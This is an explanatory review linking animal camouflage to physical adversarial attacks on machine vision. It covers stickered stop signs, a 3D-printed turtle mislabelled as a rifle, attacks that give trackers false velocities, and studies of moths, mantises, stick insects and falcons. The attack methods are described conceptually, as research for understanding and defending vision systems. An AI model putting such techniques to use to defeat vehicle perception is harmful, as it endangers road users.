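# Animal camouflage as a model for fooling machine vision

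## How machine vision is fooled, and why researchers looked to animals

Machine vision uses computers to work out what a camera image contains. Cars use it to read road signs and follow other vehicles, phones use it to sort photographs, and factories use it to inspect parts. Nearly all current systems use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable numbers. These networks do well on ordinary images but fail on some that anyone would find easy, and an attacker can cause these failures deliberately. Moths and mantises survive partly by misleading observers, a term that here includes predators, prey, people and machines. Some researchers have therefore proposed animal camouflage as a guide to making physical objects that fool machine vision.

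### Labels, boxes and tracks

Most vision networks learn from images that people have labelled with the right answers. A training program repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. After training, engineers use the network on unlabelled images, which may differ from the training set. They may show fog, another country's signs, or an object in colours that the training images didn't include. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and it usually lowers accuracy.

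A classifier gives a whole image one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each label. A classifier trained on 17 road signs will return one of those 17 even for a photograph of a cow. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) point out in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that this makes a classifier alone of little use on the road, where the sign is a small part of a crowded picture and something has to find it first.

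A detector locates objects as well as labeling them, drawing a box around each one. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLO v2, a leading detector of the time, does this. The network divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. Each proposal has a position and size, a box confidence (the estimated probability that the box holds any object) and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The program multiplies the box confidence by the probability of the most likely kind and discards the box if the product is below a confidence threshold, 25% by default. Finally, it removes boxes that largely duplicate others.

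Suppose a detector gives a box a confidence of 0.6 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5. The product, 0.30, is above the detector's threshold, so it reports a stop sign. If some change to the scene lowers the box confidence to 0.45, the product falls to 0.225, below the threshold, and the detector reports nothing, even though "stop sign" is still the most likely label for that box. An object can therefore drop out of a detector's output without resembling its background. Lowering the threshold produces more false detections, while raising it makes the detector miss more real objects.

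Driving software also has to estimate where objects are heading. It uses a tracker, a program that links the detector's boxes from frame to frame. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which each object gets an identity number and a running estimate of its position, size and velocity. The tracker predicts where each known object should appear in the next frame, matches the predictions to the new boxes and corrects its estimates. Brief detection errors have little effect. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses settings from earlier work under which a tracker running at 30 frames a second starts following an object only after six frames of steady detection and drops it only after 60 frames without a match.

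Some systems measure movement without bounding boxes, by estimating optical flow, the apparent movement of each part of an image from one frame to the next. *Detection Defenses* (2023) explains that these methods take two frames and return an arrow for every pixel.

### Adversarial examples and physical attacks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The American standards agency NIST (2025) adds in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that the input stays similar to an ordinary one, often so similar that a person doesn't notice the difference. The attacker starts with an image x whose correct label is y and looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, such that the model's answer to x + δ is no longer y. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong answer.

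Two groups showed independently in 2013 how to find such changes efficiently. Training calculates how to adjust each number in the network to reduce the loss. The same calculus can show how to adjust each pixel in the image to increase it. Doing this exactly requires access to the model's inner workings, called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit images to the model and see its answers. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a test against the worst case. Black-box attackers are less limited than they appear, because they can design an adversarial example on their own model and then try it on someone else's. If it fools the second model too, it is said to transfer. Transfer seems to happen because separately trained models learn overlapping boundaries between classes, though NIST says researchers are still trying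 to understand it.

In a physical attack, the adversarial example is a real object that a camera must photograph, rather than an edited image file. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of more than 100 studies, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trace the difficulty of these attacks to two extra steps, making the object and photographing it. Printers shift colours and blur fine detail, and the camera then loses more of the pattern, depending on distance, angle, light and weather. Faint changes rarely survive both steps, so physical attacks tend to use bold patterns that people can see but have no reason to find suspicious.

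### A stop sign and a turtle

The best-known physical attack put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, shaped the stickers to pass for graffiti and computed them with white-box access to the classifier, which was trained on 17 American road signs. The attack succeeded in all 15 laboratory photographs, taken from 5 to 40 feet away at a range of angles, and in 84.8% of frames sampled from a moving car. Some of the margins were thin. At five feet and 45 degrees, the classifier assigned 37% confidence to the speed limit and 31% to the stop sign. The team had also cropped each image to the sign by hand, and the success rate fell to about 70% with looser, partly random crops.

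The cropping turned out to matter. Lu and colleagues ran the same pictures and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both found the altered signs about as well as clean ones. The researchers argued that a neat crop presents the pattern at the same size and position every time, while a detector places its own boxes imprecisely, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled when it reaches the labelling stage. They saw no evidence at the time that any physical pattern could fool a detector.

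Eykholt and colleagues provided that evidence within about a year, in 2018. They included changes of size, position and perspective in their design, and YOLO v2 missed the stickered sign in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed to fool, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

These results may not carry over to cars on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published methods of hiding signs and tested them on four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, method and source model, only two worked, both against one car's stop-sign function, and they worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer success rate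 of 51.6% in the original papers. The tests took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park, so they covered little of the range of driving conditions.

Wang and colleagues suspect that storage explains part of the gap. In three of the four cars, the software stored a detected sign until the car had passed it, and a sign seen for one second was still stored a minute later. To fool such a car, an attack has to hide the sign throughout the approach. Storage cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, while the one car that failed had it.

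The turtle is a harder case of the viewing problem because it has no flat face to crop. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a model turtle and coloured its surface so that a standard classifier would label it a rifle, a label they had chosen at random. Their method looks for colours that mislead the classifier on average across many simulated views, rather than in one picture. The views vary in distance, rotation, lighting and printing error. The method needs white-box access to the classifier and is not guaranteed to work for views outside the simulated range.

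The classifier labelled 82 of 100 photographs of the finished turtle "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label, and labelled 2 correctly. It labelled an unaltered print correctly every time. Many of the other errors were related to the target, with "revolver" and "holster" among the most common. A baseball designed to pass for an espresso was labelled "espresso" in only 59% of photographs.

### Not detected, mislabelled, or misjudged in motion

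These cases involve different failures, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another. The detector missed the 2018 stop signs, drawing no box around them. The animal counterpart is background matching, in which an animal escapes detection because its colours and patterns resemble those of its surroundings.

The classifier responded to the turtle but mislabelled it. This resembles masquerade, in which a predator sees an animal but mistakes it for something uninteresting, such as a twig.

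A vision system can also find and name an object correctly but misjudge its movement. The nearest animal counterpart is motion dazzle, in which high-contrast patterns make a moving target's speed or direction hard to judge.

The pairs match only in outcome. A stop sign with stickers on it is still red and eight-sided, and no person would mistake the turtle for a rifle, whereas a good twig mimic fools both people and birds. Much of the dispute is about whether the similar outcomes have similar causes.

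Misjudged movement is the least familiar of these failures, and it does not simply follow from missed detections. Jia and colleagues calculated that an attacker who only wants to erase an object would have to defeat the detector for 60 frames in a row, which requires a success rate above 98% per frame. No published attack came near that rate. Creating a false velocity takes far fewer frames. If the detector briefly places an object's box slightly to one side, the tracker treats the displacement as motion and retains the error after detections return to normal. On 20 clips of recorded driving, Jia and colleagues' attack needed two to three frames on average. With three frames, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks aimed at detection alone succeeded at most 25% of the time.

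Optical flow methods can also be attacked. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) found that a patch covering about 1% of the image badly disrupted encoder-decoder networks, while networks of another design and older methods that don't use learning were less affected.

Trackers can still fail when the detector fails badly enough. Wu and colleagues attacked only the detectors, in a driving simulator and by altering images digitally. For trackers that used the older of two detectors, a standard score for tracking quality fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. In the worst case, the output contained nearly nine errors for every real object, most of them boxes drawn where there was no object.

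### Why animals, and what to copy

The sign and the turtle stood still, and their makers had tuned them to one known network. In *Bio-Inspired Adversarial Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2021) objected that a defender can replace that network at any time. They pointed instead to the praying mantis, which looks like part of a plant and rocks like one in the wind. The mantis is an appealing model because its camouflage can fool birds even though it evolved without access to the inner workings of their vision.

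Researchers have asked whether the ways animals hide can guide the design of objects that fool machine vision, and what a designer should copy. One approach is to copy the animal's appearance together with its way of moving. Another is to copy the process of evolution by varying patterns, keeping those that the observer misses, and repeating. A third approach keeps the white-box mathematics used for the turtle and borrows from nature only a disguise for human eyes, as the stop-sign stickers borrowed the look of graffiti.

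Sceptics doubt that the source of the pattern matters much. They argue that the network fails because its training images included nothing similar (a distribution shift), and that it will stop failing once engineers add such images with the right labels. The survey by Wang and colleagues gives this view some support, since it describes making adversarial examples as a search for data outside the distribution that a model has learned. But fixing the problem has proved harder than the sceptics suggest. NIST counts training on adversarial examples among the most promising defences, but notes that it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and in 2025 still listed models that are both accurate and resistant as an open problem.

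## How animals avoid being seen or recognised at rest

The ways animals hide at rest differ mainly in whether they prevent detection or recognition. A bird that overlooks a moth on a tree trunk may not have distinguished the moth from the bark, which biologists call a failure of detection. Or it may have seen something there without realising it was a moth, which is a failure of recognition. "Detection" has a narrower meaning here than in machine vision, where it includes labelling.

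Praying mantises offer examples of nearly all of these forms of camouflage. There are about 2,500 mantis species, many of which resemble flowers, dead leaves, sticks, bark or moss (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023, *Evolutionary genomics of camouflage innovation in the orchid mantis*).

### Background matching

Background matching works by preventing detection. The biologist John Endler defined it in measurable terms as colouring that is a random sample of the background at the time and place where predators are most dangerous.

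In *Animal Camouflage*, a review that combines biology with the psychology of vision, Cuthill and Troscianko (2009) explain why a pattern that is a random sample of the background can still fail to hide an animal. A lizard with one large blue patch stands out against a background of small blue patches. A sample can also cut through the background's patches, creating shapes found nowhere else in the scene. An animal that settles at random is safest in the most common colour, because it will most often land near a match, at least until predators learn to search patches of that colour.

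The textbook case is the peppered moth, which has a pale and a dark form. For *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value of peppered moth camouflage*, researchers pinned 500 artificial moths, half of each form and all baited with food, to lichen-covered trees in southern England. The pale ones had a 21% higher chance of surviving, according to the University of Exeter's *Peppered moth*. To birds, the dark form matches plain bark more closely, so the advantage depends on both the moth's colour and the trunk it rests on.

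The camouflage of bark mantises in the Amazon also depends on their background. White ones live on whitish, lichen-covered trunks and green ones on greenish-brown trunks with patches of moss. In *Crypsis by background matching and disruptive coloration as drivers of substrate occupation* (2023), de Alcantara Viana, Duarte and colleagues pinned a white and a green paper mantis, each 3.2 cm long, to every tree on a marked path and asked 21 people to find them. People took more than five times as long to find the green model as the white one on greenish-brown trunks, and more than three times as long to find the white model as the green one on whitish trunks. They also had to come closer to the matching model before they saw it.

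Because this test used people in place of birds, the team also compared photographs of real mantises and trunks using a model of a blue tit's vision. The model's unit is the just noticeable difference, and the bird cannot tell apart two surfaces that differ by less than 1. Green mantises differed from moss patches by 2.8 units in colour, which the authors consider hard to see in natural light, and by 7.2 in brightness, which should be easy to see. The mantises may still be hard to spot because the trunks vary so much in brightness.

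DNA from 13 of these mantises showed that the white and green ones belong to different genera, so they do not turn white or green to suit the tree they grow up on. The match comes from inherited colour together with where each species lives. The team did not investigate which pigments make the mantises green or white.

### Disruptive coloration

An animal can match its background perfectly and still have a visible outline, because it casts a shadow and the background's pattern stops abruptly where its body begins. Disruptive coloration disguises the outline with bold, contrasting patches that run up to the edge of the body. Eyes find objects partly by detecting edges, where brightness or colour changes sharply. The edges between dark and light patches inside the body are stronger than the true edge between a brown wing and brown bark, so the observer picks up the false edges and fails to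 assemble the shape of the animal.

The best-known test of this idea is *Disruptive coloration and background pattern matching* (Cuthill, Stevens and colleagues, 2005). The researchers made artificial moths by printing patterns on triangles of waterproof card and attaching a dead mealworm to each as the body, then pinned them to trees (University of Bristol, *What the eye doesn't see*, 2005). They measured how well each pattern worked by how quickly the mealworms disappeared.

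The experiment compared five types of moth. Three had the same browns and blacks, chosen to match oak bark. On one of these, the markings ran over the edge of the wings, while on the other two they stayed inside it. The remaining types were plain brown and plain black. The moths with markings at the edge survived best, followed by those with markings inside, then the plain ones. Since the three patterned types matched the bark about equally well, the difference in their survival must come from where the markings lay. Strongly contrasting shades also protected the moths better than weakly contrasting ones.

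Biologists disagree about whether disruptive coloration mainly prevents detection or recognition, and a mealworm's survival doesn't show which of the two failed in the bird. Cuthill and Troscianko hold that it mainly interferes with recognition. Franklin's *All camouflage strategies are not equal* (2022) groups it with background matching as a way of preventing detection. An eye-tracking experiment gives the first view some support, at least for people. Live Science's *How 'Edge' Camouflage Fools the Eye* reports that 48 people searched for computer-generated moths, and that they looked longer at moths with edge markings but missed them more often, so they were looking straight at the moths without recognising them.

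It is also unclear how conspicuous the patches can be. The zoologist Hugh Cott proposed in 1940 that some patches should blend in while others stand out as much as possible. If he is right, a black and white cow should be harder to find on black and grey rocks than a black and grey cow, which Cuthill and Troscianko call the Friesian Cow Paradox. Only three experiments had tested the idea by 2009, and they led to opposite conclusions. The answer matters for applying the principle to physical attacks, most of which use bold patterns.

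### Masquerade

To separate masquerade from background matching, Cuthill and Troscianko suggest imagining the animal on a surface of a quite different colour. An animal that relies on matching its background would be exposed. One that looks like a twig would also be easy to see, but a predator should still ignore it because it would mistake it for a twig. To their knowledge, nobody had run this experiment.

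In *Masquerade* (2010), Skelhorn, Rowland and colleagues presented domestic chicks with two species of twig-like caterpillar. They varied what the chicks had encountered beforehand and kept the encounter with the caterpillar the same. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* notes that the caterpillars lay on a blank background, so every chick could see them easily. Chicks that had encountered twigs before still approached the caterpillars more slowly and handled them more cautiously than chicks that had not. Graeme Ruxton, one of the researchers, explained in *Why nature's way of avoiding detection is smarter than first appears* (2010) that these birds had learned that twigs are inedible and saw no point in pecking at them.

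The result is strong evidence that the birds failed to recognise the caterpillars, since a difference in the birds' past experience could hardly have made the caterpillars harder to see against a blank surface. The finding applies only to caterpillars that keep still. The blog NeuroDojo (2010) pointed out that the researchers had chilled them to reduce their movement, which removed a cue that a wild bird might use.

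The resemblance doesn't have to be exact. In a further experiment with chicks, *Size-dependent misclassification of masquerading prey* (Skelhorn, Rowland and colleagues, 2010) found that caterpillars were safest when they were the same size as the twigs the birds knew, but those of a different size still had some protection. This may be why so many animals resemble twigs, leaves and stones, which come in many sizes.

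Predators use masquerade too. The ghost mantis looks like a dead, curled leaf. Scientific American's *How prey animals' prior experiences make them gullible to masquerading predators* describes how Skelhorn tested whether this resemblance helps the mantis catch crickets. He divided 36 crickets that had never encountered a dead leaf into three groups of 12. One group spent time with dead leaves, another with dead leaves covered in round white stickers, and the third in an empty arena. He then put each cricket in with a mantis.

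The mantises eventually caught every cricket, but they caught the crickets familiar with ordinary leaves sooner and with fewer failed strikes. The sticker group makes this a better experiment than simply comparing crickets with and without leaves. Crickets in that group had also learned that the objects in the arena were harmless, yet they were no easier to catch than crickets with no experience. The mantises therefore benefited only when crickets had learned that things that looked like ordinary leaves were safe. However, the groups were small, and the experiment took place in a laboratory tank.

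Outside the laboratory, it is often hard to tell masquerade from background matching. A cuttlefish can take on the colour and texture of nearby rocks, but *Finding a signal hidden among noise* notes that it is difficult to show that a predator mistakes it for a rock rather than failing to see it. The same problem arises with the green bark mantis. De Alcantara Viana and colleagues suggest that a bird might notice the mantis on a bare part of a tree trunk but take it for a small patch of moss.

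### Mimicry and the orchid mantis

A mimic resembles another organism, so an observer sees it but mistakes it for that organism. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal resembles a dangerous or foul-tasting one, and predators leave it alone. Huang and colleagues describe the newly hatched orchid mantis, which is red and black, as a mimic of a poisonous assassin bug. They base this on the likeness, since their experiments examined genes and pigments, not predators. If they are right, the disguise depends on predators already avoiding the bug.

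The categories can overlap here too. *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses* gives the example of a sea slug that lives and feeds on a toxic alga and has flaps of skin that resemble the alga's filaments. Other biologists have called it a mimic of a toxic species, but one could equally say it masquerades as a piece of seaweed.

Aggressive mimicry brings prey to the predator. Bolas spiders, for example, release chemicals that imitate the scent of female moths to attract males. The most famous supposed case among mantises is the orchid mantis, a white and pink species from the forests of Southeast Asia with flat, petal-shaped lobes on its legs. Many people believe it hides among orchids and waits for insects that fail to notice it.

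The evidence contradicts most of this. According to Science Friday's *Unraveling The Orchid Mantis Mystery*, the ecologist James O'Hanlon looked for a flower that the mantis closely resembles and never found one. The insects also sit in plain view, though they catch more prey where there are many flowers nearby, because more pollinators come past. O'Hanlon, Holwell and Herberstein (2014), in *Pollinator deception in the orchid mantis*, calculated that bees and wasps cannot tell the mantis's colour from that of local flowers. In the field, mantises sitting on their own attracted wild pollinators at a higher rate than flowers did, and caught some of them. The colour may help protect the mantis from predators, but it does not hide the mantis from prey, which must see it to be attracted.

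A second study, *The Roles of Colour and Shape in Pollinator Deception in the Orchid Mantis* (O'Hanlon, 2014), tested which features attract the insects. O'Hanlon first set out a live mantis, a painted clay and plastic model and a bare stick at each of ten places in a Malaysian forest and watched for an hour. Insects inspected the model about as often as the live mantis, and the stick far less often. He then compared models of four colours at 22 places, and the brown ones drew the fewest visits. Finally, over 20 sessions, he compared complete models with others whose petal-like leg lobes were missing or arranged asymmetrically. Neither change made a measurable difference.

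O'Hanlon concluded that the pollinators may not be mistaking the mantis for a flower. Bees are drawn to certain colours, and a patch of the right white may be enough to attract them. If so, the mantis exploits a bias in their senses without copying any particular flower. Martin Stevens, who studies animal vision at the University of Exeter, told Science Friday that colour might attract the insects from a distance while the flower-like shape still misleads them close up. The experiment can't exclude this, because O'Hanlon counted an inspection whenever an insect turned aside and hovered within about 10 cm. That behaviour reveals little about what the insect took the object for. O'Hanlon has suggested that the lobes may also help to hide the mantis from its own predators.

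The cause of the orchid mantis's colour is better understood than that of green or brown in bark mantises. Huang and colleagues traced its red and pink to xanthommatin, a pigment common among invertebrates. As the mantis grew and its red faded, the substances it uses to make xanthommatin became scarcer. Pigment extracted from young mantises turned from red to pink when the researchers added vitamin C. The gene *Scarlet* helps carry one of the pigment's ingredients into the cells' pigment granules. The related dead leaf mantis, which is brown to grey, has lost eight segments of this gene, which the researchers think might explain why it has no pink.

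### How much protection each strategy gives

Experiments on camouflage use different animals and measures, which makes it hard to compare strategies. *Comparing effectiveness of camouflage in different animals* (2022), a meta-analysis by João Vitor de Alcantara Viana and three colleagues in Brazil, therefore combined the published results. Camouflage increased predators' search time by about 63% across 63 studies and reduced the rate of attack by about 27% across 28 studies. Masquerade had by far the largest effect on search time, increasing it by 295%. The effects of background matching and disruptive coloration did not differ.

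The figure for masquerade needs some caution. Most research on masquerade has used twig-like caterpillars, and camouflage also had its largest effect in caterpillars, so the figure may partly reflect the type of prey. When a chick hesitates in front of a caterpillar in plain view, the delay is also not really time spent searching. Franklin adds that most of the studies came from the UK and the rest of Europe, with few from the tropics, where forests are often more complex and glossier and the light is different.

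Birds, fish and people did not differ significantly in how far camouflage slowed their searches or reduced their attacks, which is encouraging for applying these strategies to new observers. But all three are vertebrates with broadly similar eyes. Franklin warns that dragonflies and jumping spiders, whose eyes work very differently, might not be fooled in the same way. A camera connected to a neural network differs from vertebrate vision at least as much.

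### What a designer would have to fit

A designer who copies an animal's pattern is copying something adapted to particular conditions, including the eyesight of the animal's observers. Birds see ultraviolet light, so an insect that hides from them has to match its background in ultraviolet as well as in visible light. To record what a bird would see, de Alcantara Viana and colleagues had to remove the camera filter that blocks ultraviolet and infrared. An ordinary camera keeps that filter, so the ultraviolet part of the insect's disguise makes no difference to it. Modern uniforms, on the other hand, have to give off little infrared because soldiers use night-vision equipment. Human judgement is a poor guide to what deceives other observers. To people, the leg lobes are an orchid mantis's most flower-like feature, but they made no difference to the bees.

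Distance matters because a pattern that is visible close up blurs into a single tone further away. Cuthill and Troscianko note that the square blocks in "digital" army uniforms can conceal a soldier only when the enemy is too far away to make out the squares, since no natural background is made of squares. According to *Role of body size and shape in animal camouflage*, larger animals gain less from both background matching and disruptive coloration, which suggests that these methods would also be less effective for something the size of a car.

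Background matching is the strategy most limited by the background. An animal that moves between two habitats can adopt a compromise pattern, but Cuthill and Troscianko show that this works only if the habitats look alike, because a compromise between very different habitats matches neither. Masquerade depends less on the surroundings, as the experiment with chicks showed, which is a considerable advantage for an object that has to work in many places.

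Masquerade depends on what the observer has learned. Chicks that had never encountered a twig had no reason to avoid a twig-like caterpillar, and crickets that knew only leaves with stickers on them were not fooled by a leaf-like ghost mantis. With other kinds of camouflage, experience may instead help predators find prey. Australian Geographic's *Colour or camouflage?* describes an experiment in which researchers around the world put out more than 15,000 paper moths, some brown and some in bright warning colours. The brown ones did better where other camouflaged prey was rare, perhaps because local predators had less practice at finding it.

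## How animals hide or mislead while moving

Most of the disguises described so far work best when the animal keeps still. Tan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Antipredator defences in motion*, review many experiments in which movement gave a camouflaged animal away, sometimes before the observer had recognised it. When an animal that matches its background moves, its markings shift together against the still background and reveal its outline. Tan and Elgar (2021), in *Motion*, give the example of stickleback larvae that matched their background. Predators were less likely to detect and attack the motionless larvae than the active ones.

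Movement doesn't always ruin a disguise completely. An observer may notice that something has moved without being able to identify it. An animal tends to start moving at the edge of the observer's field of view, and may escape notice if it soon stops. From far away, a moving object that resembles its background is still harder to detect than one that doesn't.

Most animals have to move to find food and mates, and biologists have described four ways they might do so at less risk. An animal can move like something harmless, approach along a path that makes it look stationary, move so fast that its stripes blur, or wear bold patterns that make its speed or direction hard to judge. Biologists sometimes use "motion camouflage" for any concealment on the move, but strictly the term covers only the path that makes an animal look stationary.

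### Motion masquerade

On a windy day, a leaf-like insect that keeps still may be the only thing on its branch that isn't moving. Mantises, stick insects and some snakes sway, and many biologists think they are imitating plants in the wind. This would be motion masquerade, or moving like something harmless in the scene. Tan and colleagues point out that a predator could find it hard to detect a swaying insect among swaying leaves, or could see the insect and mistake it for a leaf.

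Watanabe and Yano (2009), in *Behavioral Response of Mantid Hierodula patellifera to Wind as an Antipredator Strategy*, tested whether moving in the wind helps a mantis avoid predators. In the field, the mantises walked and swayed more often when the wind blew harder. In the laboratory, they did both more often in wind than in still air, and more often in variable wind than in constant wind. Predators discovered mantises at a significantly lower rate on swaying leaves than on fixed ones. Watanabe and Yano concluded that walking and swaying in the wind reduce the risk of predation.

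The result with predators is the best evidence that any of this protects a mantis, but it doesn't show what the mantis's own swaying contributes, because the comparison was between moving and fixed leaves. Moving leaves might distract a predator, or mask the small movements of any insect on them, whether or not the insect sways with them. A stricter test would compare swaying and motionless mantises on the same moving leaves.

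The increase in walking suggests that mantises also use the wind as cover when they travel. Tan and colleagues report that mantises creeping up on prey in the wind paused when the wind stopped. Mantises have wind-sensitive hairs at the rear of the body, which may help them time their movements. The cover may also hide them from other mantises, since Tan and Elgar mention evidence that swaying helps mantises avoid detection by cannibalistic females.

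Bian, Elgar and Peters (2015), in *Swaying behaviour of stick insects*, studied swaying in females of Macleay's spectre, a large Australian stick insect. Wind started the insects swaying, but they swayed less as each trial went on. They swayed more in variable wind than in constant wind, which suggests that they control the movement and adjust it to conditions.

Bian and colleagues then compared the insects with wind-blown plants. When the insects swayed, they swung back and forth at frequencies (swings per second) similar to those of the plants. But the plants moved more strongly when the insects were not swaying, which is when a motionless insect would presumably have stood out most. The team did not test whether swaying fools predators, and left open whether it would prevent detection, recognition or both.

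In 2018, Kelty-Stephen reanalysed part of these data and proposed that the insects swayed because they were keeping their balance. People also sway slightly when they stand, as their muscles correct small shifts in posture. On this view, the insects swayed less over time because they had steadied themselves. Kelty-Stephen also thought the decline counted against camouflage as the explanation, because an insect that stops swaying while the wind still blows should become easier to see.

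In *Interpreting animal behaviors* (2023), Tan, Elgar and colleagues replied that Kelty-Stephen had misread the insects' posture. The insects in the experiment were hanging from a branch, where gravity keeps them stable, rather than perching on top of it. The researchers watched more than 300 stick insects of four species over three days and found them perching in only 60 of 1,343 observations. They also noted that the decline in swaying came from trials without plants, in which swaying could not have provided camouflage.

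Three of the four people who wrote this reply were defending their own original study, but they accepted that the data do not prove that swaying protects the insects from predators. They also warned more generally against assigning a function to a behaviour without knowing how the animal lives. This warning applies to camouflage as well as balance, because a movement can resemble that of a plant without having evolved to deceive.

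In *Age and Appearance Shape Behavioral Responses of Phasmids in a Dynamic Environment*, Pohl, Bungum and colleagues (2022) looked at how swaying relates to a stick insect's other behaviour. They ran 160 trials with two species, one that looks like a stick and one that is brightly coloured, and filmed each insect with and without five seconds of wind from a fan. Insects that spent more time on most kinds of concealing behaviour spent less time on other behaviour, but swaying was an exception. According to Tan and colleagues, Pohl's team suggests that stick insects sway between riskier activities such as exploring. There were no predators in these trials either.

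Tan and colleagues propose an experiment that could distinguish the two ways motion masquerade might work. A predator would watch an insect among moving leaves until either the insect or the leaves stopped. If the shared movement had been hiding the insect, the predator should now detect it. If the predator had already seen the insect and taken it for a leaf, it should keep treating the insect and the leaves alike. The researchers also suggest varying the predator's prior experience, as in the experiment with chicks and twigs.

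### Motion camouflage

Swaying is of limited use to an animal that has to cross open space to reach its target. Motion camouflage could help, because the animal approaches along a path that makes it look to the observer as if it is staying at a fixed point.

Suppose that the fixed point F is a bush and the observer T is moving past it. From T, everything on the straight line to F lies in the same direction as F. The mover therefore has to stay on this line, which swings round as T moves, while travelling along it towards T. Its position P is

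P = F + k(T − F),

where k rises from 0, when the mover is at F, to 1, when it reaches T.

Let F be at (0, 0), with distances in metres, and let T move from (10, 0) to (10, 4) in four seconds. If k = 0.2t, where t is time in seconds, the mover follows a slightly curved path. The last column of the table gives the mover's apparent size relative to its apparent size at the start. Apparent size is inversely proportional to the mover's distance from T.

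| Time (s) | Observer T | k | Mover P | Distance apart (m) | Apparent size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | (10, 1) | 0.2 | (2, 0.2) | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | (10, 2) | 0.4 | (4, 0.8) | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | (10, 3) | 0.6 | (6, 1.8) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | (10, 4) | 0.8 | (8, 3.2) | 2.2 | 4.6 |

After four seconds, the mover is at (8, 3.2), which is on the line from T back to the bush. If it had travelled straight ahead to (8, 0), T would have seen it about 42 degrees away from the bush. But the mover now looks about 4.6 times larger than at the start, and more than half of that growth came in the last second. Biologists call this expansion looming, and it makes many animals flee. Tan and colleagues therefore expect motion camouflage to work best against observers that are poor at judging depth and detecting looming. The camouflage also works only for T, since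 an observer away from the line would see the mover leave the bush.

The fixed point can also be infinitely far away. The lines between the mover and the observer then stay parallel, so the observer always sees the mover in the same compass direction, like an object on the horizon.

Srinivasan and Davey described motion camouflage in 1995, after studying how male hoverflies follow females. Mizutani, Chahl and Srinivasan later found motion-camouflage paths in 6 of 15 encounters between territorial male dragonflies, some relative to a nearby fixed point and others relative to an infinitely distant one. However, Tan and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell a deliberate path from one that fits by chance. A matching path also doesn't show that the other insect failed to notice the approach. Some of the more direct evidence of deception comes from people, who were susceptible to motion camouflage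 in computer simulations.

Bats can follow such a path to catch prey quickly rather than to hide. Ghose, Horiuchi and colleagues (2006), in *Echolocating Bats Use a Nearly Time-Optimal Strategy to Intercept Prey*, filmed eight big brown bats catching insects in a dark room and analysed 30 captures. The prey was a mealworm on a thread in half of the captures and a flying mantis in the other half. The researchers plugged the mantises' ears with Vaseline because mantises dive out of the way when they hear a bat's ultrasonic calls. The bats manoeuvred to keep the insect in a nearly constant horizontal direction, as in the version with an infinitely distant fixed point.

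Camouflage is an unlikely explanation for the bat's path, since the chase takes place in darkness and the bat's calls reveal where it is. Ghose and colleagues showed mathematically that the path is fast. If the bat matches the insect's sideways movement across the line between them, the line keeps its direction and the rest of the bat's speed goes into closing the gap. This gives the quickest interception if the insect flies straight at a constant speed, and the best course at each moment if it keeps turning.

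The evidence from falcons has also weakened. *Falcons pursue prey using visual motion cues* (Kane and Zamani, 2014) compared videos from cameras on the heads and backs of hunting falcons with simulated pursuits. Science News' *Head cam shows how falcons track prey* reported that the falcons used a form of motion camouflage, appearing stationary to their prey until the final seconds.

*Terminal attack trajectories of peregrine falcons* (Brighton, Thomas and Taylor, 2017) found almost the opposite. The researchers used satellite positioning to record 55 attack passes by captive peregrines, most of them at dummy prey. The direction from falcon to target kept changing and became steadier only towards the end. In videos of attacks on live birds, it stayed within 3 degrees either way over the last one or two seconds. None of the attacks on live birds ended in a kill, so successful attacks may look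 different.

The peregrines' paths fitted proportional navigation, a steering rule that most guided missiles use. The falcon turns N times as fast as the line to its target rotates. If the line rotates by 10 degrees a second and N is 2.6, the falcon turns by 26 degrees a second. A high N soon stops the line from rotating, which produces motion camouflage as a side effect. When N is close to 1, the falcon chases its target from behind. Proportional navigation reproduced 46 of the 55 passes to within a set error, while a rule of steering straight towards the target reproduced 35.

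The median N was 2.6 for peregrines, below the range of 3 to 5 typical of missiles. In *Attack behaviour in naive gyrfalcons*, Brighton, Chapman and colleagues (2021) found a median of only 1.2 when 13 young gyrfalcons first chased a robotic target. Experienced gyrfalcons might steer differently. If falcons use this rule, they need no separate strategy for looking stationary, and at such a low N they would often not look stationary.

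### Masking an approach with moving stripes

A predator cannot choose a path that hides looming, the expansion of its image as it approaches. The broadclub cuttlefish may be able to mask this expansion, according to *Stealth and deception* (Santon, Troscianko and colleagues, 2025). When this cuttlefish approaches a crab, it turns its head white, points six arms forward in a cone and spreads its two broadest arms to the sides. It then passes dark stripes down its head and arms until it strikes. The researchers suspected that the stripes' downward movement masks the expansion that would otherwise warn the crab.

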